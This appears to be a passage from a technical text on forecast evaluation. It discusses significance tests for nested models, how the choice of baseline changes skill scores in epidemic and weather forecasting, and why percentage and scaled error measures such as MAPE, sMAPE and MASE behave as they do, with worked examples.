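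A non-significant test result does not prove that two forecasts are equally accurate. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) tested two sets of neural networks against persistence on the S&P 500 index over 966 trading days. The test statistics were +1.35 and +1.15, so neither set showed skill, and persistence was slightly but not significantly more accurate than both. The paper attributes the lack of significance to low statistical power and warns against concluding that the networks match persistence.

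### When the method contains the baseline

Many methods include their baseline as a special case. The mixture of persistence and climatology becomes persistence when the weight on the last value is 1. A regression that adds an interest rate to the last value of a share index becomes persistence when the coefficient on the interest rate is zero. Statisticians say these methods nest the baseline, and the Diebold–Mariano test must be used with care when comparing the two.

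Suppose the baseline really is the best forecast, so the true coefficient is zero. The method still has to estimate it, and the estimate will not be exactly zero. Its forecasts differ from the baseline's by a gap $g_t$ that is pure noise. As with the random walk, any departure from the best forecast adds its square to the expected squared error:

$$\text{MSE of the method}=\text{MSE of the baseline}+\text{average of } g_t^2.$$

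If the baseline's MSE is 1.00 and the gap between the two forecasts is typically 0.3, the method's MSE will be about 1.09. The larger model is less accurate on average, even though its extra variable does no harm in principle. With more training data, the variable's estimated coefficient approaches zero and the two forecasts become almost identical. The differences $d_t$ then shrink towards zero, which makes the usual normal approximation less reliable.

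The Clark–West adjustment subtracts the average of $g_t^2$ from the method's MSE before comparing it with the baseline's. *Stablecoins as Dry Powder* (2026), a study of risk in cryptocurrency markets, uses this adjustment. A significant result in the method's favour is then evidence that the extra variable has some predictive value, but the method's forecasts may still be less accurate than the baseline's. For example, if the method's MSE is 1.02, the baseline's is 1.00 and the average of $g_t^2$ is 0.05, the adjusted MSE is 0.97. The result may be significant in the method's favour even though its unadjusted MSE is 2% higher than the baseline's.

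Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to how much of this literature uses the Diebold–Mariano test. The test was meant for comparing forecasts, whatever their origin, but researchers mostly use it to compare models by holding back part of the data and treating it as unseen. Diebold recommends simpler procedures that use the whole sample for choosing between models. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the test would have had few uses if it were confined to forecasts from human judgement, because few such records exist. Diebold's distinction is helpful for judging skill, because someone who wants to know whether a set of forecasts beat a baseline can test the losses as they stand. Finding out whether a variable matters calls for a test designed for that purpose.

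For nested methods, where the baseline is a special case of the larger model, the ordinary test tends to favour the baseline at short horizons. In *DMARIANO*, a forum thread on the site of the statistics software company Estima, a poster who wrote a survey with the economist Mike McCracken recommends a bootstrap as the most accurate method. A bootstrap simulates the distribution of the statistic by resampling the data. The ordinary test is easier to run, though, and if it still favours the larger model at a short horizon, that is a good sign that the larger model is more accurate.

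## Choosing the baseline, and how much the choice changes the verdict

On MAE, the sales forecast had a skill of 0.47 against the overall mean and −0.33 against the seasonal naive forecast. Both figures are correct, so judging whether the method is worth using requires deciding which baseline is appropriate.

### The case for the strongest free forecast

Skill is how much more accurate a method is than the forecasts its user could make with almost no effort. Several such forecasts are usually available, and a sensible user would choose the most accurate, so a method has skill only if it beats the best of them. The shop could copy last year's figures in a minute and have an MAE of 3, so it gains nothing from a method with an MAE of 4, even if that method easily beats the overall mean. Murphy started from this principle when arguing for the mixture of persistence and climatology as the baseline.

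The weakest step is assuming that the user knows in advance which baseline is best. An evaluator who tries many baselines on the test data and keeps the most accurate sets too strict a standard, because part of that baseline's advantage is luck. Suppose ten baselines are equally accurate in the long run, but in a short test their errors scatter independently around the same level, with a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest of the ten errors will on average be 7.7% below that level, so a method exactly as accurate as the baselines would have a skill of about −0.08. Real baselines tend to miss on the same occasions, which makes the effect smaller.

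Even a good rule for choosing in advance achieves only part of the improvement possible with hindsight. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 24 forecasting methods on 67 months of data from 1,887 business customers of a marketplace. Their selection rule closed 55% of the gap between doing nothing and choosing with hindsight.

Choosing baselines late can also make a method look better, if its developers leave out one that beat it. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* specified only a last-value baseline in advance. It later added an extrapolation of recent growth and an exponential smoothing model, to provide comparisons that were simple but not completely naive. The paper reports which baseline came first, so readers can judge the late additions.

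Scores are hard to compare when the baseline changes from case to case. If persistence is the strongest baseline one week ahead and climatology is the strongest ten weeks ahead, a skill of 0.2 against the strongest baseline means something different at each horizon. A baseline's strength can also depend on how finely the data are split. In the marketplace data, the company's own production baseline ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the market total and 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers. Its rank worsened at every step as Islam and Mohammed split the market into smaller groups.

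Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using one baseline for every task. *fev-bench* (2025), which tests time-series models, uses the seasonal naive forecast. A fixed baseline can still affect which method comes first, depending on how the evaluator averages. Suppose method A has errors of 2 and 6 on two tasks and method B has errors of 4 and 4.

| Baseline's errors on the two tasks | Average error ratio, A | Average error ratio, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
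|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The ordinary average of the error ratios ranks A first with one baseline and B first with the other. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, ranks A first with both, because changing the baseline multiplies every method's result by the same factor. *fev-bench* uses the geometric mean partly for this reason. The choice of baseline can still change how many methods beat it.

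A different objection to using persistence as the baseline is that persistence is often a large part of what makes a forecast useful, as it was for the winter outlooks during the El Niño of 1997–98. Evaluators should publish both skill and raw error, because skill helps users decide whether to pay for a forecasting system and raw error helps them decide how much to rely on its forecasts.

None of these objections changes the unfavorable verdict on the sales method. Seasonal naive is an obvious baseline for quarterly data, and an evaluator could have chosen it before year 4 began.

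### Ten baselines for the same forecasts

In *Mind the Baseline* (2025), Manuel Stapper and Sebastian Funk compared research teams' submissions to COVID-19 and influenza forecasting hubs with ten baselines. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which one was used.

Their software package, documented in *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, shows how wide the idea of a baseline can be. It offers ten models:

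- the last value, repeated;
- the mean of recent observations;
- a smoothed distribution of past values;
- values from similar dates in earlier seasons;
- a fitted trend line;
- a rule that detects whether recent values are rising, falling or stable;
- exponential smoothing;
- a model that separates season from trend;
- a regression on past values and past errors (ARMA);
- a similar model for counts (INARCH).

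Many forecasters would consider the last four to be forecasting methods rather than baselines. Excluding them may narrow the range of 10% to 93%.

Stapper and Funk also set out criteria for a suitable baseline, and none of the ten baselines met them all. One reason is that well-calibrated baselines were not necessarily accurate. A forecast is well calibrated if its intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, for example 95% of the time for a 95% interval.

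A badly calibrated baseline can have a better expected CRPS than a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose a series is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and successive weeks have a correlation of 0.9. A climatology forecast with the same mean and spread is perfectly calibrated and has an expected CRPS of 5.6. A persistence forecast whose stated standard deviation is half what it should be has 95% intervals that contain the outcome only 67% of the time. Its expected CRPS is 2.7, less than half as large, because its centre is typically much closer to the outcome. An evaluator who insists on calibration would choose climatology, while one who wants the baseline that is hardest to beat would choose persistence.

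Some baselines also produced substantially different rankings of the forecasting models. The ranking can change when the evaluator averages separate ratios, as in the example of methods A and B, or when teams skip some weeks or places, which is common in the hubs. It stays the same if every model forecasts the same targets and the evaluator divides each model's average error by the baseline's, because dividing by a common number preserves the order. Stapper and Funk stress careful selection of the baseline for collaborative projects like the hubs, where many teams need a fair comparison, and recommend ways to make evaluations fairer when no ideal baseline exists.

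The strongest baseline can also change within a single disease. *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models* (Keyel and Kilpatrick, 2023) used the CRPS to compare ten baselines on yearly counts of severe West Nile virus cases in US counties. In the 159 counties where the virus appeared in at least half the years, the best baseline was a negative binomial distribution, which suits uneven counts, fitted to each county's past. In the 1,880 counties where it appeared less often, always forecasting zero cases did as well as the negative binomial. Zero was the best forecast in 8 of 18 years in these counties, compared with 2 of 18 in the first group.

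The county's average, the baseline behind R-squared, was among the weakest in both groups. Drawing at random from the same past counts did much better because it gave a distribution instead of a single number. Repeating the previous year's count was not the best baseline in any year. Keyel and Kilpatrick point out that these data have no clear trend, and that baselines relying on the recent past would do much better if there were one. They advise researchers to report several baselines.

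### The hubs and their flat line

The US influenza and COVID-19 hubs judge every team against the flat-line baseline, which repeats the latest weekly value. Their main measure is the relative WIS, a model's weighted interval score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts its team chose to submit. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead, and Cramer and colleagues report those for COVID-19 deaths.

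| Forecasts | Models with a relative WIS below 1 | Relative WIS of the hub's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 0.82 |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 deaths, April 2020 to October 2021 | 18 of 28 | 0.61 |

The ensemble is the hub's combination of the submitted forecasts. The counts include both the ensemble and the baseline. Excluding these two, 5 of 21 models beat the baseline in the first influenza season, 11 of 16 in the second, and 17 of 26 in the COVID-19 study.

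The jump between the two influenza seasons is weak evidence that the models improved. In the scored part of the 2021–22 season, from late February 2022, admissions were moderate and changed fairly slowly, which favors a flat-line forecast. In 2022–23, weekly admissions climbed to 26,600 in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. The baseline's average WIS rose from 17 to 68 and the ensemble's from 14 to 52, so both got worse, the baseline proportionally more. The set of groups also changed, and only 13 qualified in both seasons.

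Adjusting for difficulty can reverse a verdict. In 2022–23, the InfluPaint model had an average WIS of 61, lower than the baseline's 68, but a relative WIS of 1.05. Its team had submitted only 76% of the possible forecasts, and those were evidently easier than average. Changing the scale of the data can also reverse a verdict. The JHU_IDD-CovidSP model had a relative WIS of 1.88 on admissions but 0.82 on their logarithms, where a given percentage error counts about the same in a small state as in a large one.

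For COVID-19 deaths, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The models were less accurate at four weeks, but the baseline's score nearly doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1. Earlier influenza evaluations, which used a baseline built from past seasons, showed the opposite pattern. According to ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models*, most models consistently beat that baseline one and two weeks ahead, but fewer did at three and four weeks. The diseases and targets differ, but we would expect this reversal because of the crossover between persistence and climatology.

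The flat line also copies reporting errors. Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline's largest errors tended to follow weeks in which a state had reported a backlog of old deaths. The baseline then forecast the same inflated number for the next four weeks, while most other models avoided this error. Part of their skill therefore came from cleaning the data, which is useful but different from predicting the epidemic.

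For COVID-19 deaths, the ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 locations, although its relative weighted interval score ranged from 0.4 in New York to 0.9 in Vermont. For influenza, it matched or beat the baseline in 47 of 52 jurisdictions in 2021–22 and in all of them in 2022–23. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25 and found the ensemble among the top forecasts every year. No type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and this relationship was statistically significant in four seasons.

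These findings compare models with one another, so they depend less on the baseline than a count of successes does. Claims about progress over time depend on it more. In the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026), Lauren White cites the ensemble's growing improvement over the baseline as evidence that influenza models are getting better, but also asks whether some seasons are intrinsically harder to forecast. Improvement over a flat line is not enough to show that the models are getting better, because it grows in any season with steep rises and falls, as it did in the two-peaked season of 2024–25.

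*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* acknowledges that its choice of baseline affected the scores and that the right baseline for epidemics is not obvious.

### Chance, persistence and the WMO standard

Weather forecasters have long had the same choice of baseline. Many scores for yes-or-no forecasts measure skill against random forecasts that predict the event as often as the forecasts being scored. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, 60% of rainy days follow another rainy day, and a weather model that forecasts rain on 30 days is right on 82 of the 100 days. Random forecasts of rain on 30 days would be right on 58 days on average, and persistence would be right on 76. The model's skill is 0.57 against chance, (82 − 58)/(100 − 58), but only 0.25 against persistence, (82 − 76)/(100 − 76).

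Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, compared chance and persistence as baselines, using invented cases and the UK Met Office's 2006 forecasts of rain, cloud cover and visibility. The equitable threat score measured skill against chance, and a score based on the odds of a correct forecast measured it against persistence. Persistence was the harder baseline to beat overall. An earlier conference abstract, *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (2007), argues for persistence because an expensive computer model should be able to beat the assumption that tomorrow will be like today.

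Mittermaier also found that skill against persistence can change when the model's accuracy does not, because the accuracy of persistence varies with the weather. In the rain example, suppose that in a more settled spell 80% of rainy days follow another rainy day. Persistence is then right on 88 days, and a model that is still right on 82 has a skill of −0.50 against persistence. Its skill against chance is still 0.57. An evaluator who tracks a model from year to year only by its skill against persistence could mistake settled weather for a decline in the model.

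For long-range forecasts, covering 30 days to two years ahead, the usual baseline is climatology. WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, in text dating from 2005 to 2007, prescribes climatology for skill scores based on squared error. It recommends damped persistence as an optional second baseline for sea temperatures in the central Pacific. Ordinary persistence is "never recommended" with squared error, because forecasts beat it too easily. The Met Office's *Technical User Guide* still cites this standard as the source of its procedures for seasonal forecasts.

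Mittermaier's advice and WMO's rule are compatible. Tomorrow's weather is highly correlated with today's, so persistence is a hard test, but the correlation between one season's average and the next is usually well below one half. WMO also advises against damped persistence for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, where year-to-year variability differs considerably between seasons. An anomaly carried over from one season can therefore be the wrong size for the next.

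The WMO standard also requires the climatology for each year to be the average of all the other years, so that the baseline doesn't use the value it is predicting. With $n$ years, this makes the baseline's MSE $(n/(n-1))^2$ times that of an average that includes the year being scored. The increase is 23% with ten years of data and 7% with thirty.

Maillier argues in *Can We Really Trust Long-Range Weather Forecasts?* that neither chance nor ordinary persistence is an adequate baseline for seasonal forecasts, because random forecasts ignore the persistence in the data and simple persistence ignores its variability. Maillier tested the Met Office's winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that influences European winters, against a simple time-series model. Over 59 winters, the official forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.07 and the simple model had 0.89, so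 the official forecasts had a skill of −0.20 relative to the simple model.

### Choosing a baseline for a new problem

Suppose a clinic has six years of monthly patient numbers and wants forecasts up to a year ahead. It sets aside the last year as the test period and uses the first five to make every choice below.

The clinic first chooses the season length. Monthly data usually have a season of 12 steps, which the clinic can check by seeing whether the same months are busy every year. Hourly data often have both a daily and a weekly pattern, and a season of 168 hours captures both. The clinic then subtracts each calendar month's average from its data and works with what is left. Otherwise, the autocorrelation at 12 months would be high merely because Januaries resemble one another.

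The next step is to estimate the autocorrelation of these anomalies at each horizon. Suppose it is 0.80 at one month, 0.51 at three, 0.26 at six and 0.07 at twelve, the anomalies have a standard deviation of 10 patients, and there is no trend. The formulas for persistence, climatology and their mixture then give the expected RMSE of each baseline.

| Candidate baseline | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
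|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly averages | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Persistence of the anomaly | 6.3 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| Damped persistence | 6.0 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

The table is only a guide, because with 60 months of data each autocorrelation has a standard error of at least 0.13. The clinic cannot tell whether the true autocorrelation at three months is above or below 0.5, where persistence and climatology are equally good. It should therefore also test every candidate with a rolling evaluation within the five training years. If patient numbers were growing, as in the sales series, seasonal naive could well beat the monthly averages in that test.

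Knowledge of the subject can narrow the choice of baseline. The organisers of the forecasting challenge described in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* used the historical mean for each day of the year, with a spread taken from past years, because freshwater conditions depend strongly on the time of year.

Before looking at the test year, the clinic writes down its baseline, the data used to fit it, the error measure and the horizons. It can commit to a rule instead of a single forecast, such as "whichever candidate had the lowest training error at this horizon". The baseline may then differ between horizons, but nobody can change it after seeing the results. If the method being tested gives probabilities, the clinic should also check on the training data how often the baseline's intervals contain the outcome.

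The clinic should then report at least two baselines. The strongest candidate shows what the method adds, and a common simple one allows comparison with other studies. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a 2020 set of guidelines, asks researchers to justify their comparator. If a published model has already clearly beaten the simple baselines, the guidelines recommend comparing with that model as far as possible.

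Suppose the clinic's new method has an RMSE of 5.5, 8.0, 9.4 and 9.9 at the four horizons. These values are 60%, 41%, 31% and 27% lower than those of seasonal naive, but 8%, 7%, 3% and 1% lower than those of damped persistence. The method may be worth using for forecasting the next three months, if the gain is statistically significant, but for planning a year ahead the monthly averages are practically as good.

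## Why raw and percentage errors fail across series of different scales

The clinic could compare methods directly on their RMSE because it had only one series. This doesn't work for a shop that has to choose one forecasting method for many products, when it sells 10,000 units of one product a week and 10 of another.

| | MAE, product selling 10,000 | MAE, product selling 10 | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
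| Method A | 500 | 2 | 251 |
| Method B | 490 | 8 | 249 |

Method B has the lower average, although its errors on the small product are four times as large as A's and almost as large as the product's sales. In effect, the average describes only the first product. The ranking also depends on the units. If the shop counts the first product in boxes of 100, its MAEs become 5 and 4.9, and the same forecasts give averages of 3.5 for A and 6.45 for B.

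An average MAE is sensible if a unit of error costs the shop the same for every product, but it is a poor guide to which method forecasts most products well.

This problem affected the 1982 M-competition, a well-known comparison of forecasting methods on 1,001 series. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts that one researcher declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Another researcher then showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings.

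Armstrong and Collopy also ranked the competition's methods on several small groups of series and checked whether the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.20 with RMSE and 0.50 with percentage errors. They did not test the MAE, which should be somewhat more stable because it does not square large errors.

A measure for comparing methods across many series should not depend on units. It should also work when the data include zeros or negative values, treat overestimates and underestimates alike, and always give a finite result. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, add that it should be easy to interpret and that a few extreme cases should not dominate it.

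### Percentage errors

The obvious remedy is to divide each error by the outcome. The mean absolute percentage error is

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{|y_i|},$$

usually multiplied by 100. It is very popular in business. In three surveys that Gneiting lists, from 1995, 2006 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors.

The MAPE does not depend on whether the shop counts units or boxes, but it divides by zero whenever a product has a week without sales. Some software skips those weeks. As *Error measures* points out, the MAPE is then the same whether the forecast for such a week was 100 or 1,000, although the difference matters a great deal to a shop that ordered the stock.

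Percentage errors also make sense only if zero means none of the quantity. If the temperature is 1 °C and the forecast was 2 °C, the percentage error is 100%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 33.8 °F and the forecast was 35.6 °F, so the error is 5.3%.

Even when every outcome is positive, the MAPE favours low forecasts. A nonnegative forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but one that is too high has no such limit. Davydenko and Fildes credit a simple example of this bias to Kolassa and Schütz (2007), *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE*. If demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50, the natural forecast is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE.

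To find the best forecast $x$, consider raising it slightly. The error grows for every outcome below $x$ and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. Dividing by the outcome $y$ gives each of these changes a weight of $1/y$, so low outcomes count more. The expected MAPE is lowest where the total weights on the two sides are equal:

$$\int_{10}^{x}\frac{dy}{y}=\int_{x}^{50}\frac{dy}{y}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{x}{10}=\ln\frac{50}{x}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\sqrt{10\times 50}\approx 22.4.$$

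The expected MAPE is 38% for a forecast of 22.4 and 44% for a forecast of 30. A shop that chose its method by MAPE could therefore order 7.6 units too few in an average week.

The bias can be much larger. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, the forecaster who knew the true expected value had a MAPE about 18 times that of the pessimist who always forecast 0.05. Prices near zero were so common that the best forecast under MAPE was the smallest positive number a forecaster could choose.

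Percentage errors can also give contradictory results on real data. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, studied a maker of household and personal care products whose managers had adjusted 4,779 of 6,882 computer-generated sales forecasts. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the median percentage error from 25.0% to 20.0%.

Most of the managers' adjustments to the forecasts were increases. When a manager raised a forecast and sales then turned out low, the MAPE divided a large error by a small number. The median percentage error avoids this problem but ignores how large the worst half of the errors are. When Davydenko and Fildes instead compared each product's MAE before and after the adjustments, they found an average improvement of 10%.

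### The "symmetric" percentage error

The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{a_i},\qquad\text{where } a_i=\frac{|y_i|+|\hat y_i|}{2}.$$

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error gives the same result if you swap the forecast and the outcome, and for positive values it never exceeds 200%. But Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* that it treats forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low. If sales are 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%. Forecasts of 50 and 200 both have an error of 67%, although 200 is twice as far from the outcome.

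The table shows which constant forecast is best on average when demand is spread evenly between 10 and 50.

| What each error is divided by | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing (MAE) | 30.0 |
| The outcome (MAPE) | 22.4 |
| The forecast | 36.1 |
| The average of the two (sMAPE) | 30.5 |

In this example the sMAPE removes nearly all of the bias. It is more biased when demand can fall close to zero. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the forecast with the lowest sMAPE is about 56, not 50, so it favours forecasts that are too high.

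The sMAPE fails when demand is often exactly zero. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that the error for a zero outcome is 200% whatever the forecast. The exception is a forecast of zero, for which the formula divides zero by zero. Suppose an item sells 10 units on two days in five and none on the other three. Every positive forecast gets 200% on the days without sales, so those days don't affect which positive forecast scores best. Forecasting 10 every day gives an sMAPE of 120%, while forecasting the average of 4 gives 154%. If the evaluator counts a correct forecast of zero as no error, always forecasting zero gives a lower sMAPE still, 80%.

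Several formulas share the name sMAPE, and some leave out the absolute values in the denominator. With an outcome of 2 and a forecast of −3, such a formula gives an "absolute" error of −1,000%. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* notes that researchers have published incorrect limits for these formulas, giving a range of −200 to 200 for one that is unbounded.

Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposes measuring error by the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome. Forecasts of double and half the outcome then count as equally wrong, and the average absolute value is lowest when the forecast is the median, which is 30 in the example with demand between 10 and 50. This measure works well for quantities that are always well above zero, but it is undefined when the forecast or outcome is zero or when they have opposite signs.

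### Dividing by the naive forecast's error

Another approach is to divide each error by the error of a persistence forecast for the same date. In an example from Armstrong and Collopy, the outcome is 115, the method forecasts 120 and persistence forecasts 105. The errors are 5 and 10, so the relative absolute error is 0.5.

Dividing a method's error by the error of persistence works in any units and with negative values. It also allows for some series being harder to forecast than others. But if the series does not change, the error of persistence is zero and the ratio is infinite, or undefined if the method is also exactly right.

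An average of error ratios can be unreliable even if persistence's errors only come close to zero. Suppose that the errors of the method and of persistence are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero. The size of the method's error divided by that of persistence exceeds 10 in 6.3% of cases, 100 in 0.64% and 1,000 in 0.064%. Ratios ten times as large are about a tenth as likely, so those between 100 and 1,000 add about as much to the average as those between 10 and 100. Each further tenfold range adds about the same amount again, so the average has no finite value. In practice, the average of a large sample would depend heavily on its few most extreme ratios.

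Armstrong and Collopy reduced this problem by replacing ratios above 10 with 10 and those below 0.01 with 0.01, then taking the geometric mean or the median. They found that this ranked methods more consistently across small groups of series than MAPE or RMSE did.

The geometric mean of error ratios can favour a method that is usually close but occasionally very wrong. Davydenko and Fildes simulated one such method and a second with normally distributed errors, giving both the same expected squared error. The geometric mean was 0.69, making the first method appear 31% better. When they reduced the second method's errors so that it was clearly better on squared error, the geometric mean still favoured the first, at 0.76.

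Counting how often a method beats persistence avoids extreme ratios, and it was the most consistent measure in Armstrong and Collopy's tests. But a method that wins narrowly nine times and loses badly once scores 90%.

### Dividing by average demand

An evaluator can also avoid dividing by individual outcomes by adding up the errors first:

$$\frac{\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|}{\sum_i y_i}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{mean demand}}.$$

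Kolassa and Schütz explain that this is a weighted MAPE in which each percentage error counts in proportion to demand. Weeks without sales cause no problem unless there are no sales at all. The denominator is the same whatever the forecast, so the best forecast is the one with the lowest MAE, which is 30 for demand between 10 and 50. (For slow-selling items this can still be zero, as with any multiple of the MAE.)

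The shop must calculate the ratio separately for each product. Dividing the total error for both products by their total sales gives 5.0% for both methods, because the product selling 10,000 again dominates the totals. Averaging the two products' ratios gives 12.5% for method A and 42.5% for method B.

The ratio of MAE to the mean works best when the mean is stable. The candidate forecasts for the quarterly sales series had an MAE of 4, which is 18% of mean sales in the training years but 15% of mean sales in year 4. The gap would be larger for a product that was growing quickly. Strong seasons cause a similar problem, because a test period that covers only the quiet months can have a much lower mean than the whole year. For data that can be negative, such as share returns, the mean may be close to zero, which can make the ratio very large.

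Mean demand is also a poor guide to how hard a series is to forecast, as in the earlier example of demand that stays between 1,998 and 2,002.

Extreme values can still affect the average across products. In the study of managers' adjustments, the average ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.37 after the adjustments, which suggests slight harm. When Davydenko and Fildes removed the most extreme 5%, the average was 0.33 before the adjustments and 0.31 after them.

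### Three ordinary series

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tested measures that earlier researchers had recommended for comparing methods across series. Their three real series were one from the M3 forecasting competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. They forecast each series with four simple methods, which were the historical mean, persistence, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend to the smoothing. They scored the forecasts on the training data and on later data.

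The results contained many infinite and undefined values. The lubricant series included months with no sales and the Disney series included returns of exactly zero, so calculating percentage errors meant dividing by zero. Some Disney returns were negative, which made some sMAPE values negative. The M3 series had no such zeros, but consecutive values were sometimes equal, which gave persistence an error of zero and made relative errors infinite or undefined.

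Only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was usable on these series. It divides the errors by the average absolute error of one-step persistence forecasts on the training data. That average is zero only if every training value is the same.

Hyndman and Koehler were proposing the MASE, and they chose the series to expose the weaknesses of other measures. Their argument only requires such series to be common, though, and repeated values and months without sales certainly are. The demonstration shows that the MASE can be calculated where other measures cannot, but not that it ranks methods more accurately.

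The choice of error measure often matters less when every measure can be calculated. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large comparison in which different measures ranked methods in much the same way. In Armstrong and Collopy's data, the average rank correlation between six measures rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with 90. But all of their series had a meaningful zero, so none posed the problems that temperatures or share returns do. Adding series does not help if a measure is infinite for one of them, because the average is then infinite too.

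## The mean absolute scaled error and its treatment of seasonality

The MASE compares a method's errors in the test period with the typical size of the changes in the training data. If the training values are $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and the method forecasts the next $n$ values, then

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\dfrac1n\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_{T+i}-y_{T+i}\right|}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}.$$

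The numerator is the test-period MAE. The denominator, the scale factor, is the training-data MAE of a forecast that always repeats the value from $m$ steps earlier. For data without seasons, $m$ is 1 and the scale factor is the average absolute change from one step to the next. For seasonal data, $m$ is the seasonal period, so a quarterly series has $m=4$ and the scale factor is the average absolute change from the same quarter of the previous year.

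In the sales series, nine of the eleven absolute changes between successive training quarters are 10 and the other two are 8, so the scale factor with $m=1$ is their mean, 9.64. Each quarter is 2 above the same quarter a year earlier, so the scale factor with $m=4$ is 2.

| Forecast for year 4 | MAE | MASE with m = 1 | MASE with m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate method | 4.0 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| Persistence | 6.5 | 0.67 | 3.25 |
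| Seasonal naive | 3.0 | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| Seasonal naive plus 2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Each column divides every MAE by the same number, so the choice of $m$ cannot change the ranking of methods on a single series. But it changes the candidate's score almost fivefold, from well below 1 to well above 1.

If the shop had recorded these sales in single items instead of thousands, the candidate's MAE would be 4,000 and the scale factors 9,636 and 2,000, so its MASE would still be 0.42 or 2.0. Adding a constant to the whole series doesn't change the MASE either, because the constant cancels in every subtraction. A temperature forecast therefore has the same MASE in Celsius and Fahrenheit, whereas its percentage error can change from 100% to 5%.

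### Why the scale factor comes from the training data

The MASE takes its scale factor from the training period, which usually has far more data than the test period that a relative MAE uses. The sales series has eleven quarterly changes in training and only four quarters in the test year.

The scale factor also depends only on the training data, so it is fixed before anyone scores a forecast. If persistence is almost exactly right during a short test period, a ratio based on its test errors becomes enormous, but the MASE does not. The fixed denominator leaves forecasters' incentives unchanged, for the same reason that a base rate set in advance keeps the Brier skill score proper.

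The MASE works even with only one forecast for each series. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that a relative measure needs several forecasts of the same series. With one forecast, the relative MAE is one error divided by another, which may be zero.

The scale factor is zero only if every training value equals the value $m$ steps before it. This happens in a flat series and, when $m$ is seasonal, in a series that repeats its season exactly. For a flat series, aeon's Python function *mean_absolute_scaled_error* returns a very large number instead of infinity.

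Software does not always follow the definition. In tidymodels, a family of R packages, the MASE function scales by the seasonal naive error of the test period unless the user supplies the training error. With $m=1$, the changes within the test year are 9, 12 and 11, so the scale factor is 10.67 and the candidate's score falls from 0.42 to 0.38. With $m=4$, the scale factor cannot be computed from a four-quarter test period, because no two values are a year apart.

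### What a value of 1 means

A MASE of 1 means that the method's test errors are, on average, as large as the naive forecast's errors on the training data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* applied the measure to the M3 competition with $m=1$ and explained that a value of 2 meant the test errors were about twice the one-step naive errors from the training period.

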